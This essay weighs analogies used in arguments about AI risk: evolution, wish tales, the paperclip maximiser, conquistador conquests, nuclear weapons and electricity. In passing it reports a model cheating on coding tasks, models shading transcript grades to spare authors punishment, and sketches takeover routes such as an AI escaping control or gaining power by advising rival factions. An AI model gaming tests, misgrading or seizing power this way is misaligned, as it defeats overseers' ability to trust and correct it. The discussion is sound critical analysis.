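Some writers use evolution to explain how AI systems might develop the wrong goals. In this comparison, natural selection stands for the training process, and the human brain stands for the AI system. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* illustrates the comparison with a program that learns to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm plays the game, and an outer algorithm keeps editing the inner one to improve its play. In humans, the brain runs the inner algorithm, and evolution was the outer one.

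The worry is that the inner algorithm may end up pursuing something other than what it was trained for. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, clearly explains the version of this argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but it did so through contradictory drives, including hunger, sex and status. Some people now join monasteries, and many use contraception. Similarly, a company might train a system to follow commands or keep users engaged, and get one whose aims have little to do with either.

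Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection works differently from gradient descent, the method developers use to train today's models. Natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing the animal learned during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts all of a neural network's internal parameters. They therefore think human learning is the closer parallel. For example, a person who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably agree. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, notes a related difference in an argument about abilities. When a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost and the next generation inherits only a slight change in traits, whereas a neural network keeps the changes from each training step.

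These differences seriously weaken the comparison with evolution, but the comparison with upbringing also has problems. People often break rules that they sincerely learned as children, and a child starts with human instincts. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison that falls between the two. A breeder chooses traits and usually gets them, sometimes along with unintended ones, such as the bulldog's trouble with breathing. This analogy seems fairer than the other two because it includes a trainer with intentions and still allows for surprises. It is less useful as a slogan because it doesn't tell people whether to expect only the intended traits or harmful side effects as well.

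### The daughter who won at chess

A reader using the name Dwarf Planet responded to Ezra Klein's March 2023 New York Times column on the risks of AI with a story about chess. The commenter had taught a daughter to play when she was very young, and for years had held back so that she could sometimes win. When she was thirteen, the two became equals within a few weeks, and soon afterwards the parent was losing every game. The commenter wrote that parents want their children to surpass them, but that AI developers are creating "entities whose motives are not human". The commenter predicted that people will soon begin to lose every game against these entities, and that "our turn in the sun will be over".

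The forum post *An AI risk argument that resonates with NYTimes readers* reported that the comment became the column's most recommended. One reader of the post counted 910 recommendations. That was only slightly ahead of the next comment, which had 877, and a recommendation doesn't show what the person liked. Another reader suspected that many of those recommending the comment were thinking about losing their jobs.

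Readers of the post also disagreed about whether the comment was an argument at all. One called it invalid and asked whether the parent's time was really over because a daughter had become better at chess. Another had read it as an emotionally compelling anecdote. The reply was that the final paragraph makes, or at least presupposes, several claims that not everyone accepts. That seems right, since the comment makes one claim about being overtaken and another about motives, and the story supports only the first.

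The story shows that a long lead is no protection against being overtaken, and that losing it can feel sudden even when nobody makes a sudden leap. Chess organisations rate players by the Elo system, in which a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9 per cent, an equally rated player 50 per cent, and a player 400 points above about 91 per cent. A child who improves steadily will go from nearly always losing to nearly always winning, with only a short period of close games. Contests between people and AI systems could follow the same pattern wherever a modest advantage usually decides the result. One reader objected in 2023 that AI might never reach human level outside constrained tasks such as chess. General-purpose systems have since improved so much that this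 objection has lost most of its force, although a struggle for control of the future, unlike chess, would have no fixed rules and no agreed way of winning.

The claim about motives has no such support. If anything, the story suggests the opposite, because the daughter presumably went on loving her parent after she started winning. Children have always overtaken their parents, mostly without disaster. The commenter recognises this and says that AI is different. That is more careful than the gorilla problem, which doesn't mention the difference between a creature that evolved and a system that people train. But the alarming conclusion depends on a single clause about non-human motives, for which the comment gives no evidence. The commenter also calls developers "summoners", which suggests demons, so readers are already thinking about sinister motives when they reach that clause.

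### Wishes granted too exactly

Old tales about wishes and magical servants are more directly about goals than comparisons with animals or children are. Scientists were using them to discuss machines long before modern AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener cited the sorcerer's apprentice in a 1960 paper on automation and published a book called *God & Golem, Inc.* in 1964. Russell uses King Midas in *Human Compatible*, and Bostrom begins *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows.

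| Tale | What it makes easy to accept about AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| King Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. | A goal can sound good and omit something vital. | Midas can't try out his wish first. Developers can test a system, at least while it is weak. |
| A genie grants a wish in a way that the wisher never intended. | No wording covers every case. | Many genies are tricksters. The technical argument doesn't need malice. |
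| A sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. | Starting a powerful process may be easier than stopping it. | The broom doesn't resist being stopped; the apprentice has merely forgotten the spell. |
| A rabbi brings a clay golem to life to protect his community, and in some versions it runs wild. | A maker's good intentions don't guarantee safety. | The tale doesn't explain why the golem changes. |
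| Sparrows go looking for an owl chick to raise as a helper before they know how to tame owls. | People should learn to control a powerful creature before they acquire one. | Owls eat small birds, so the fable assumes the dangerous motive from the start. |

Writers on AI most often use such tales to warn that a servant may follow the literal words of a wish and ignore what the wisher took for granted. Strictly, only the stories of Midas and the genie fit that description. The apprentice's broom does what he wanted at first, but he cannot stop it, and the sparrows go looking for an owl to serve them before they learn how to tame one.

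Yudkowsky develops the lesson in more detail in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The user could add that she must be alive, and then that she must be uninjured, but each new wording would leave out something else the user cares about. Yudkowsky argues that this is because human values have high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest exact description of them would be very long.

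An obvious objection today is that nobody has to write out that description. People who ask a current language model how to get their mother out of a fire can expect it to tell them to call the fire brigade. One reader of AI Impacts' list said the argument about bad goals had been much more compelling when natural language understanding seemed hard. The reader pointed out that today's models learn about the world from human writing and then work as assistants, so they have a fairly sophisticated grasp of human motives.

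Some wish stories are open to this objection because they present the harm as a failure of understanding. In *The Dark Green Bottle*, a short story about a wish-granting spirit, a man has visions of what the spirit has done to other people. A king turns his daughter into a golden statue. A queen wishes for happy subjects, and the spirit's fingers pull their faces into permanent smiles. The man concludes that the spirit will misunderstand his intent whatever he wishes for. He also sees a spirit in a clear bottle that pays attention to intent, and it seems safe to him. A reader could reasonably infer that better understanding would solve the problem.

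Yudkowsky rejects that inference. In a note he added to his essay in May 2024, he writes that he never claimed a superintelligence would be unable to understand or predict human values. The complexity of those values matters because developers would have to get the system to care about them, and it could understand them without caring about them. Similarly, many people know that natural selection favoured reproduction but have no children.

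The distinction is sound and refutes the simple version of the objection, but it does not show that AI systems will fail to care. A genie's character is already formed when it leaves the bottle, whereas developers shape a model's tendencies with the same training that gives it its understanding, and may succeed with both. Some evidence suggests they don't always succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, regularly cheated on coding tasks. If the model could also have explained what the programmer wanted, this looks like a small case of a wish granted too literally. Barnett and colleagues, who reject nearly everything else in the book, accept that reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing the intended task, is among the more plausible future risks because existing systems already do it. They still see a large gap between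 cheating on a test and killing everyone.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known modern tale of this kind is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Bostrom first described in 2003, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022). An AI system's only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a system with roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start to manufacture them. A much more intelligent system would get more paperclips by taking control of all the matter it could reach, which would leave nothing for people.

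The tale combines the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, two of the ideas behind Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*. *Paperclip maximizer*, another version of the same entry, explains why the goal is so dull. Nobody is likely to build such a system, and paperclips lack the emotional associations of curing cancer or winning wars, so the listener can concentrate on the logic. The dullness also makes the tale easy to laugh at, and some listeners conclude that the worry is literally about paperclips.

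Popular retellings also tend to change the cause of the disaster. In the familiar version, an owner asks a machine for paperclips, and the machine lacks the common sense to ask how many. This is essentially the Midas story, and it is open to the objection that language models understand intentions. The name "squiggle maximiser" suggests a different version, in which nobody asked for paperclips. The developers wanted something sensible, but training produced a system that values some worthless molecular shape. A more careful instruction would prevent the disaster in the first version but not in the second. Both versions assume a system with one goal and no limit on how far it will pursue it. A system with many moderate tendencies might behave differently.

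### The parables of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares open the chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with parables. In one, which Alexander quotes at length, gods compete for dominion over the Earth, each with its own family of living things. About two million years ago, the god of the hominids announces that it has almost won. The scorpion-god objects that hominids have no armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god can't see how their metabolism could produce rocket fuel. A bacteria-god says that brains have not been much of an advantage so far.

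The parable makes it easy to accept that intelligence can give a creature powers nobody would predict from its body. It does this better than the gorilla problem because it shows how reasonable the mistaken forecasts sounded. But the authors chose the winner knowing how the game turned out. A parable set two million years ago could have given the same boast to the god of any other large-brained animal, and that god would have been wrong. The bacteria-god also has a stronger case than its role suggests, since bacteria are still thriving.

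Another parable is about alien birds that care how many stones they keep in their nests. The book later compares an AI system's indifference to human flourishing with our failure to make sure that our houses contain a prime number of stones. The parable resembles Yudkowsky's older *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, about a species that sorts pebbles passionately but can't explain why some heaps are correct. Both tales support the idea that a value can seem self-evident to those who hold it and arbitrary to everyone else. They don't establish that AI systems will be as foreign to us as the birds, which have never read anything humans wrote. The most advanced systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking, as Collier points out in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk.

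The stories about Mink, a chatbot trained to maximise engagement, are closer to AI. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and keeps people in cages, where they must chat with it and express delight. In later versions, Mink may prefer artificial partners and kill the human ones, want strings of odd text more than conversation, or prefer angry partners. The sequence explains well why an AI's final goal might be hard to guess, but these complications are all invented.

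Reviewers disagreed sharply about the parables as writing. Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, said that they had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". Grace Byron of the Washington Post, quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025), thought that there were too many of them and that they sometimes read like gibberish. Transformer's reviewer found them often effective but needlessly self-referential. Alexander called them cute. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praises the writing throughout and describes the audiobook narrator's rendering of the parables as hilarious, though the reviewer admits to being a huge fan of Yudkowsky's fiction. Wikipedia's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports an equally wide range of opinions about the whole book. Stephen Marche of the New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual, while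 the Guardian's reviewer praised its clarity.

Most of this is a matter of taste. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* observes that for a book whose central claim is that everyone will die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct. The best criticism on that question comes from Ball, who noticed that sceptics in the parables scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character and soon die horribly. The author of a parable decides who is right, so the sceptic's death is not evidence against scepticism. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, makes a similar complaint about the book's real examples. Yudkowsky and Soares recall dangers that people wrongly played down, such as leaded petrol, but say little about predicted disasters that never came, such as Malthus's population catastrophe. Shariatmadari adds that Yudkowsky once expected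 nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. He also acknowledges that a serial pessimist can still be right, and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book.

Barnett and colleagues object that the parables take the place of evidence. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink's makers, but effectively no empirical research. They admit that an online appendix lists real incidents, though they think these show human failings more than alien ones. Their complaint has some force, because the book's claim is about existing training methods, which researchers can study. But they use homely comparisons too. To argue that friendly behaviour is good evidence of friendly motives, they imagine a colleague who brings cookies to the office, whom nobody would suspect of plotting to poison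 everyone. We trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people who do this. The dispute is over whether AI systems resemble such people, so the comparison assumes its conclusion, just as Bostrom's owl does.

Miller (2025), in *Book Review*, answered Yudkowsky and Soares's book in its own style, with a tale about an adventurer who finds a sealed brass vessel in a desert ruin. His main criticism is that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. He qualified this in a 2026 repost of *Book Review*, after a report by Anthropic in which researchers asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74 per cent of the time, but only 3 per cent of the time when positive grades would lead to punishment instead. Miller takes this as a sign that models might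 be starting to want things. If so, they appear to want to spare somebody a punishment, which is much less strange than wanting a prime number of stones.

### What a familiar plot costs

People told stories about creations turning on their makers long before any machine could do so. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rebel and destroy humanity. Audiences who know these stories need little explanation to follow a new one of the same kind.

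Old tales make the danger easier to remember, but they also supply a cause and a moral that may not belong to the technical argument. Midas was greedy, Frankenstein was ambitious and the apprentice was lazy, so a listener can easily conclude that AI would be safe in the hands of wiser or more modest people. The technical argument is that even careful developers with good intentions can fail.

Stories also make the risk easier to dismiss. The middle of Yudkowsky and Soares's book tells the story of Sable, an AI system that escapes its developers' control, steals cryptocurrency and releases a disease that causes cancer. Ball described the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi", and Barnett and colleagues wrote that its ideas might make interesting speculative fiction. Alexander, who takes the risk seriously, also thought Sable's story sounded like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. He argues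 that each twist gives readers another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. He particularly dislikes the new technique that suddenly makes Sable much more capable, because it conveniently produces the abrupt change Yudkowsky and Soares expect and many other researchers doubt. He prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, because its AI systems gain control gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons.

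Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated part of this in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, where they say that the story is not a prediction. They write that stories can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot, but that a route made up of several plausible choices soon becomes very unlikely. They argue that the outcome may still be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. That position is coherent, but Sable's story can illustrate only a few of those routes. The claim that most of the others end in the same place depends on the premises about goals and power.

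A familiar plot is still a bad reason to dismiss the danger, just as the story of Noah is no reason to ignore a flood warning. Finding an AI catastrophe plausible mainly because it resembles *Frankenstein* is the same mistake in reverse, since Shelley knew nothing about how AI systems would work.

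## Comparisons with events in history

Comparing AI to a real event, such as the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire or the American development of the atomic bomb, can sound more like evidence than comparing it to a story such as Frankenstein. But the speaker chooses the event, and that choice can settle questions that the technical argument was meant to answer. For example, comparing AI to an invading army assumes that it is an agent with its own aims, while comparing it to electricity assumes that it isn't.

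### Munich or Korea

In 1965, officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration argued over which precedent should guide their decision on Vietnam. According to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on metaphors for AI, the dispute was ultimately between those who thought the situation "more like Munich" and those who thought it "more like Korea". At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of avoiding war, but were at war with him a year later, so the comparison supported escalation. The essay treats Korea as a quagmire, which was a reason to stay out of Vietnam.

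Comparing Vietnam to Munich implied that the enemy was an aggressor who would keep advancing until somebody stopped him, while comparing it to Korea implied that the main danger was the war itself. Both comparisons were misleading in different ways, according to the essay. People could also draw opposite lessons from the same precedent, because the Korean War was costly and inconclusive but had saved South Korea from conquest. This does not prove that Johnson would have acted differently without the comparisons, since officials can pick a precedent to suit a decision they already favour.

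The essay discusses Richard Neustadt and Ernest May's book *Thinking in Time*, then recommends stating how the present case differs from the precedent as well as how it resembles it. The table lists these differences and similarities for three precedents that people use for AI.

| Precedent | What AI would be | Who would do the harm | What the precedent suggests doing | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
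| European conquest in the 1500s | An agent with its own aims | The AI system, probably with human allies | Keep such a system from gaining a foothold | The conquerors arrived with their own ambitions. Developers train AI systems. |
| Nuclear weapons | A weapon | Whoever controls it | Get it first, or agree on limits and stop its spread | A bomb has no goals and can't choose a target. |
| Electricity and industrialisation | A tool | Careless or greedy people and companies | Adapt, and regulate particular uses | People had to design every better dynamo. AI can help to design better AI. |

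### Small armies and large empires

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, uses three sixteenth-century campaigns as counterexamples to the assumption that an AI system would need god-like powers to take over the world. Some people assume this because the system would start out in a laboratory with few resources and would have to be stronger than everybody else combined. Hernán Cortés began his campaign against the Aztecs in 1519, and Francisco Pizarro began his against the Incas about a decade later. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

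The Spanish invaders had better technology, but not overwhelmingly better. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many gave up their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. They were nearly annihilated several times. Kokotajlo explains their success by treating conquest as largely diplomatic. An invader can start small, win a battle, gain allies and use them in the next one, and some rivals will join without a fight.

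Readers objected that this leaves out disease. Smallpox, measles and other infections from the Old World devastated American societies, and one reader understood historians to agree that disease mattered far more than technology or strategy. Kokotajlo replied that disease can't explain Albuquerque's victories, because it didn't help Europeans to conquer Asia. He also argued that an epidemic could hardly have removed more than 90 per cent of an empire's strength, so an invader who had faced odds of a thousand to one would still face odds of a hundred to one. His critic thought that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people may also lose its chain of command, and with it much more than nine-tenths of its power. For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to periods of chaos and disruption, but dropped the qualification after reading three long histories. The dispute matters for AI because,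 if disease was the main cause, the American conquests are better evidence about pandemics than about what an opponent with slightly better weapons and plans can do.

Local allies, who by Kokotajlo's own estimate made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army, raise a different difficulty. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the allies so outnumbered the Spaniards that the conquest was in many respects a civil war between native peoples. The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) complained that earlier historians had already debunked much of what Restall attacks, which at least suggests that other historians shared his doubts about the traditional story.

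Kokotajlo can accept all this, since allies are central to his explanation, but including them changes the lesson. In the popular version, a superior newcomer defeats everybody, whereas in the version with allies it succeeds because the locals are divided and each group hopes to use it against the others. That hope wasn't obviously foolish, since the Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, received better treatment than other peoples afterwards. An AI system might similarly gain power by advising one human faction against another, until the faction it advised could no longer do without it. Preventing that would mean stopping rival governments and companies from depending on systems they can't control, which is quite different from preparing for a war between humans and robots.

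The conquests refute the claim that a small force can never take over a much larger society, but they don't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo started with two extreme cases, predicted that there would be others, and found Albuquerque after 20 minutes of searching. Asked about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved, and admitted that he didn't know the full answer for the rest of the world. Like the gorilla problem, the conquests show only what a more capable party can do, not what it will want.

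### The bomb and the power station

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 said that the world should give preventing extinction from AI the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Read literally, this compares only how much attention the risks deserve. It can't be describing how AI would cause harm, because the two examples cause harm in different ways. A virus has no intentions, while a nuclear war normally begins with somebody's decision. This vagueness may have made the statement easier to sign, both for people who feared runaway systems and for people who feared human misuse. But a listener who remembers only the nuclear comparison may think of AI as a weapon.

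In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The comparison implies a government programme with a definite goal and a rival close behind. But the project's history complicates the case for speed. Many of the scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany turned out to be nowhere near building one. The American lead over the Soviet Union lasted only four years.

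A common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that bombs don't act by themselves. Someone worried about misalignment can argue from this that the comparison understates the danger. A government decides when to use its bomb, and deterrence depends on that control, whereas a misaligned AI system might harm its owner first. A sceptic can use the same objection to argue that the comparison overstates the danger, because a tool that does nothing unless people use it is a problem of human conduct, which governments have some experience with. The two disagree about whether AI systems will act on goals of their own, and nuclear history provides no evidence about that.

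In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with otherwise harmless AI applications, though people often choose nuclear weapons instead. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race in nuclear power. People felt the effects of poor safety locally, and the backlash severely limited the industry in many countries. Narayanan and Kapoor expect careless use of AI to cause mainly local harm too, so they see no straightforward reason for governments to compete by lowering safety standards. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

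The comparison with a nuclear power station suits a faulty medical program better than a system that could copy itself to computers abroad. Even the harm from a power station accident can cross borders, as the fallout from Chernobyl did in 1986. A listener would need to know how far the harm from an AI failure could spread before choosing between the bomb and the power station as a comparison.

The comparison with the bomb also suggests a remedy, since governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Some people want similar limits on AI, such as export controls, licences for powerful models and bans on releasing models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They also fear that relying on a few suppliers would create single points of failure, and cite the computer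 worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Even someone who accepts the technical argument should take these objections seriously, because they concern feasibility and side effects, though that person may think imperfect limits are better than none.

### Races, brakes and guardrails

People often describe AI development as a race even when they don't mention bombs. *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent research, reports that media coverage presents AI development as a war, a race and sometimes a dance. Stone warned in March 2026 that the image of a race emphasises speed over safety and ethics, and may lead to policies that favour quick wins.

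Calling AI development a race implies that the first to finish wins. According to the technical argument, the first developer to build a misaligned superintelligence would lose along with everybody else. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is no finishing line, because a country's advantage depends on how well it spreads AI through its economy over many years. They also point out that American rhetoric about racing China has concentrated on building models, and that they had seen no corresponding rush to adopt AI haphazardly. Regulation hadn't obviously stopped either, since US state legislators introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone.

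Races between companies provide more hopeful comparisons. American meatpackers, steamboat operators and mine owners once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. These examples are good evidence that competition needn't reward recklessness when a regulator can punish it and people can trace the harm to a product. They are weaker evidence about competition between the United States and China, because no regulator has authority over both.

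People who talk about speeding up or slowing down AI are comparing it to a vehicle. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) uses this language to argue, on national security grounds, that the West must not decelerate its defences while adversaries accelerate their means of attack. Braking seems reckless if the vehicle is racing a rival, but sensible if it is heading for a cliff, so the comparison helps only after a listener has decided which situation is real.

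Even "guardrails", which sounds purely cautious, carries an assumption about where AI is going. *Metaphors for AI* reproduces a joke by Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, about a headline about the head of Anthropic warning that AI could be on a dangerous path without guardrails. Stilgoe asked whether guardrails would help in that case or whether people should move to a different path. Guardrails keep traffic on the road to the same destination, but people who think companies shouldn't build superintelligence at all object to the destination.

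### Electricity and the factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI mainly with electricity, computers and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as normal too. They later wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done.

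"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and their adoption. Electric dynamos did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The benefits came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers. AI seemed to be following the same pattern in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

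Slow adoption also gives people time to catch failures. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip maximiser with the example of a robot sent to a shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good reply to the version of the story in which a machine takes an order too literally, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well until it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that better AI also helps detect it. They may be right, but the history of electricity is not evidence for this, because electrical machines did not behave differently when engineers were watching.

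The comparison also affects when laws should be passed. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it would have been futile, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, to try to predict electricity or computers. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, connects this passage with the view that new safety laws against catastrophic harm from AGI would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. That is a fair worry about detailed rules, but if nobody can foresee what a technology will become, confident reassurance is premature too. Industrial societies could also learn from injuries and pass factory laws afterwards, which wouldn't be possible after a permanent loss of control. In the meantime, Narayanan and Kapoor want early-warning systems, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help whichever precedent turned out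 to be closer.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a long reply from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, whatever cautious hospitals do. One study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another that use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. These figures conflict less with the small share of working hours than they seem to, because a doctor who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but adds almost nothing to the hours. All these figures are also old by the standards of the field.

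The reply's more important point is that AI companies can use their own systems to speed up research immediately, without waiting for factories to be rebuilt. If this led to far more capable systems, the history of electrification would be a poor guide to what followed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

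Two other replies challenge the choice of precedent. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI "normal" or continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* treats even the Industrial Revolution as too small a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people turned to work that used their brains, but it is unclear what they would turn to if machines replaced brain power too.

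Narayanan and Kapoor openly assume that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for familiar patterns to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Their critics think that a technology able to take over intellectual work, including research on itself, is already different enough to need its own forecast. Much of the dispute is therefore about who has to provide the evidence, and calling AI "normal" puts the burden of proof on the critics.

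### How comparisons reach laws and courts

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023) collects 55 analogies for AI and sorts them into five categories: what AI is (a brain, an alien or a black box), how it works (an agent or a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave or a being with moral claims), what people use it for (a weapon or an adviser), and what side effects it has (a pollutant or a source of existential risk). Nuclear weapons and electricity both belong to the category about use. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons directs policymakers' attention to arms races and proliferation, while comparing it to electricity directs their attention to industry and the distribution of wealth.

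Maas identifies five stages at which analogies influence how a technology is treated. The first is invention. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and research moved away from machines that think. Analogies also affect which scholars study a technology and which dangers reach the political agenda. Campaigners helped get blinding lasers banned by stressing the gruesome injuries they cause, but similar appeals worked less well against "killer robots".

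The fourth stage is policymaking. For over a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land or sea, which supported the creation of a Cyber Command. Proposals for international AI bodies contain less obvious comparisons. Calling for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests that AI needs inspectors, and calling for a version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, suggests that it needs shared research. The last stage is legislation and the courts. Opponents of image generators have called them collage tools, which implies copying. Defenders compare them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which implies that no copying took place or that any copying was fair use.

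Most of these examples are case histories, so it is difficult to know what would have happened under another name. The US military, for example, had other reasons to want a Cyber Command. Maas also reports a 2011 experiment in which most people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended law enforcement. A smaller majority of those who read about it as a "virus" did the same, and that group gave more weight to measures resembling public health.

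Maas holds that an analogy can't really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This seems too generous to historical comparisons, which usually depend on claims that can be false, such as that disease mattered little in Mexico or that the damage from an accident will stay local. He does warn that analogies can lead people to see features a technology doesn't have, and that entrenched ones can lead to ineffective or dangerous laws.

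### One premise counted three times

A listener who hears several comparisons may treat each one as a separate piece of evidence. In an illustrative case, a listener puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. After hearing the story of Cortés, the listener doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5 per cent (2 ÷ 21). The listener then hears about gorillas, and about the daughter who overtook her parent at chess, and doubles the odds each time, which brings them to 8 to 19, or about 30 per cent (8 ÷ 27).

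That calculation is correct only if the three comparisons are independent. They may all rest on the same premise, that the more capable party wins. If so, someone who already accepts the premise because of Cortés learns nothing more from the other two, and their estimate should stay at 9.5 per cent. If the other two each raise the odds by a fifth, the estimate should be about 13 per cent. If the premise was already part of the reasoning behind the original 5 per cent, even the first doubling was a mistake.

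Reassuring comparisons can mislead in the same way. A listener who starts by putting the risk at 5 per cent and halves the odds once each for electricity, computers and the internet ends up at about 0.7 per cent. But all three comparisons may rest on the same premise, that people adopt new technologies slowly and stay in control of them. If so, the listener should halve the odds only once, which gives about 2.6 per cent.

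## Describing AI as a mind or as a machine

Speakers who avoid comparisons with gorillas, conquistadors or electricity still have to choose words for an AI system. If they say that a system "wants" money or has "escaped", listeners picture a creature with wishes of its own, and loss of control seems likely before anyone has argued for it. Researchers call this anthropomorphic language, meaning wording that gives a machine human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding. Mechanical terms such as "program" or "pattern-finder" can prejudge the argument just as much, because they make a takeover by the same system sound very unlikely.

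| Phrase | What listeners may infer | A more careful description | What still needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wants money" | It has desires and may be greedy. | It tends to choose actions that bring in money, even when circumstances change. | Whether training gave it that tendency, and how far it will go |
| "It escaped" | It was a captive and wished to be free. | It is acting outside the limits its developers set. | Whether it would resist when they tried to stop it |
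| "It lied" | It knew the truth and meant to deceive. | It produced a false statement. | Whether it gives the right answer when a false one brings no advantage |
| "It's only a program" | It follows instructions that somebody wrote. | Developers trained it on examples and can't fully explain its behaviour. | Whether they can predict and correct what it does |
| "It finds patterns in data" | It sorts information and does nothing else. | It uses patterns from its training to produce text, plans and computer commands. | What those plans and commands could achieve |

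### Why people see a mind

Part of the effect may come from grammar. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts ChatGPT where readers expect an intentional speaker. They think such grammar may strengthen the habit of seeing minds in machines without being its cause. The habit is older than chatbots. In a classic psychology experiment, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, conflict and fear. One proposed explanation is that evolution favoured animals that see agents too often, because mistaking a bush for a predator does little harm, while mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal.

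People tend to perceive agents that aren't there, such as a predator in the bushes, so they have good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot has a mind. But sometimes there is a predator, so this tendency is a poor reason to conclude that no AI system pursues goals.

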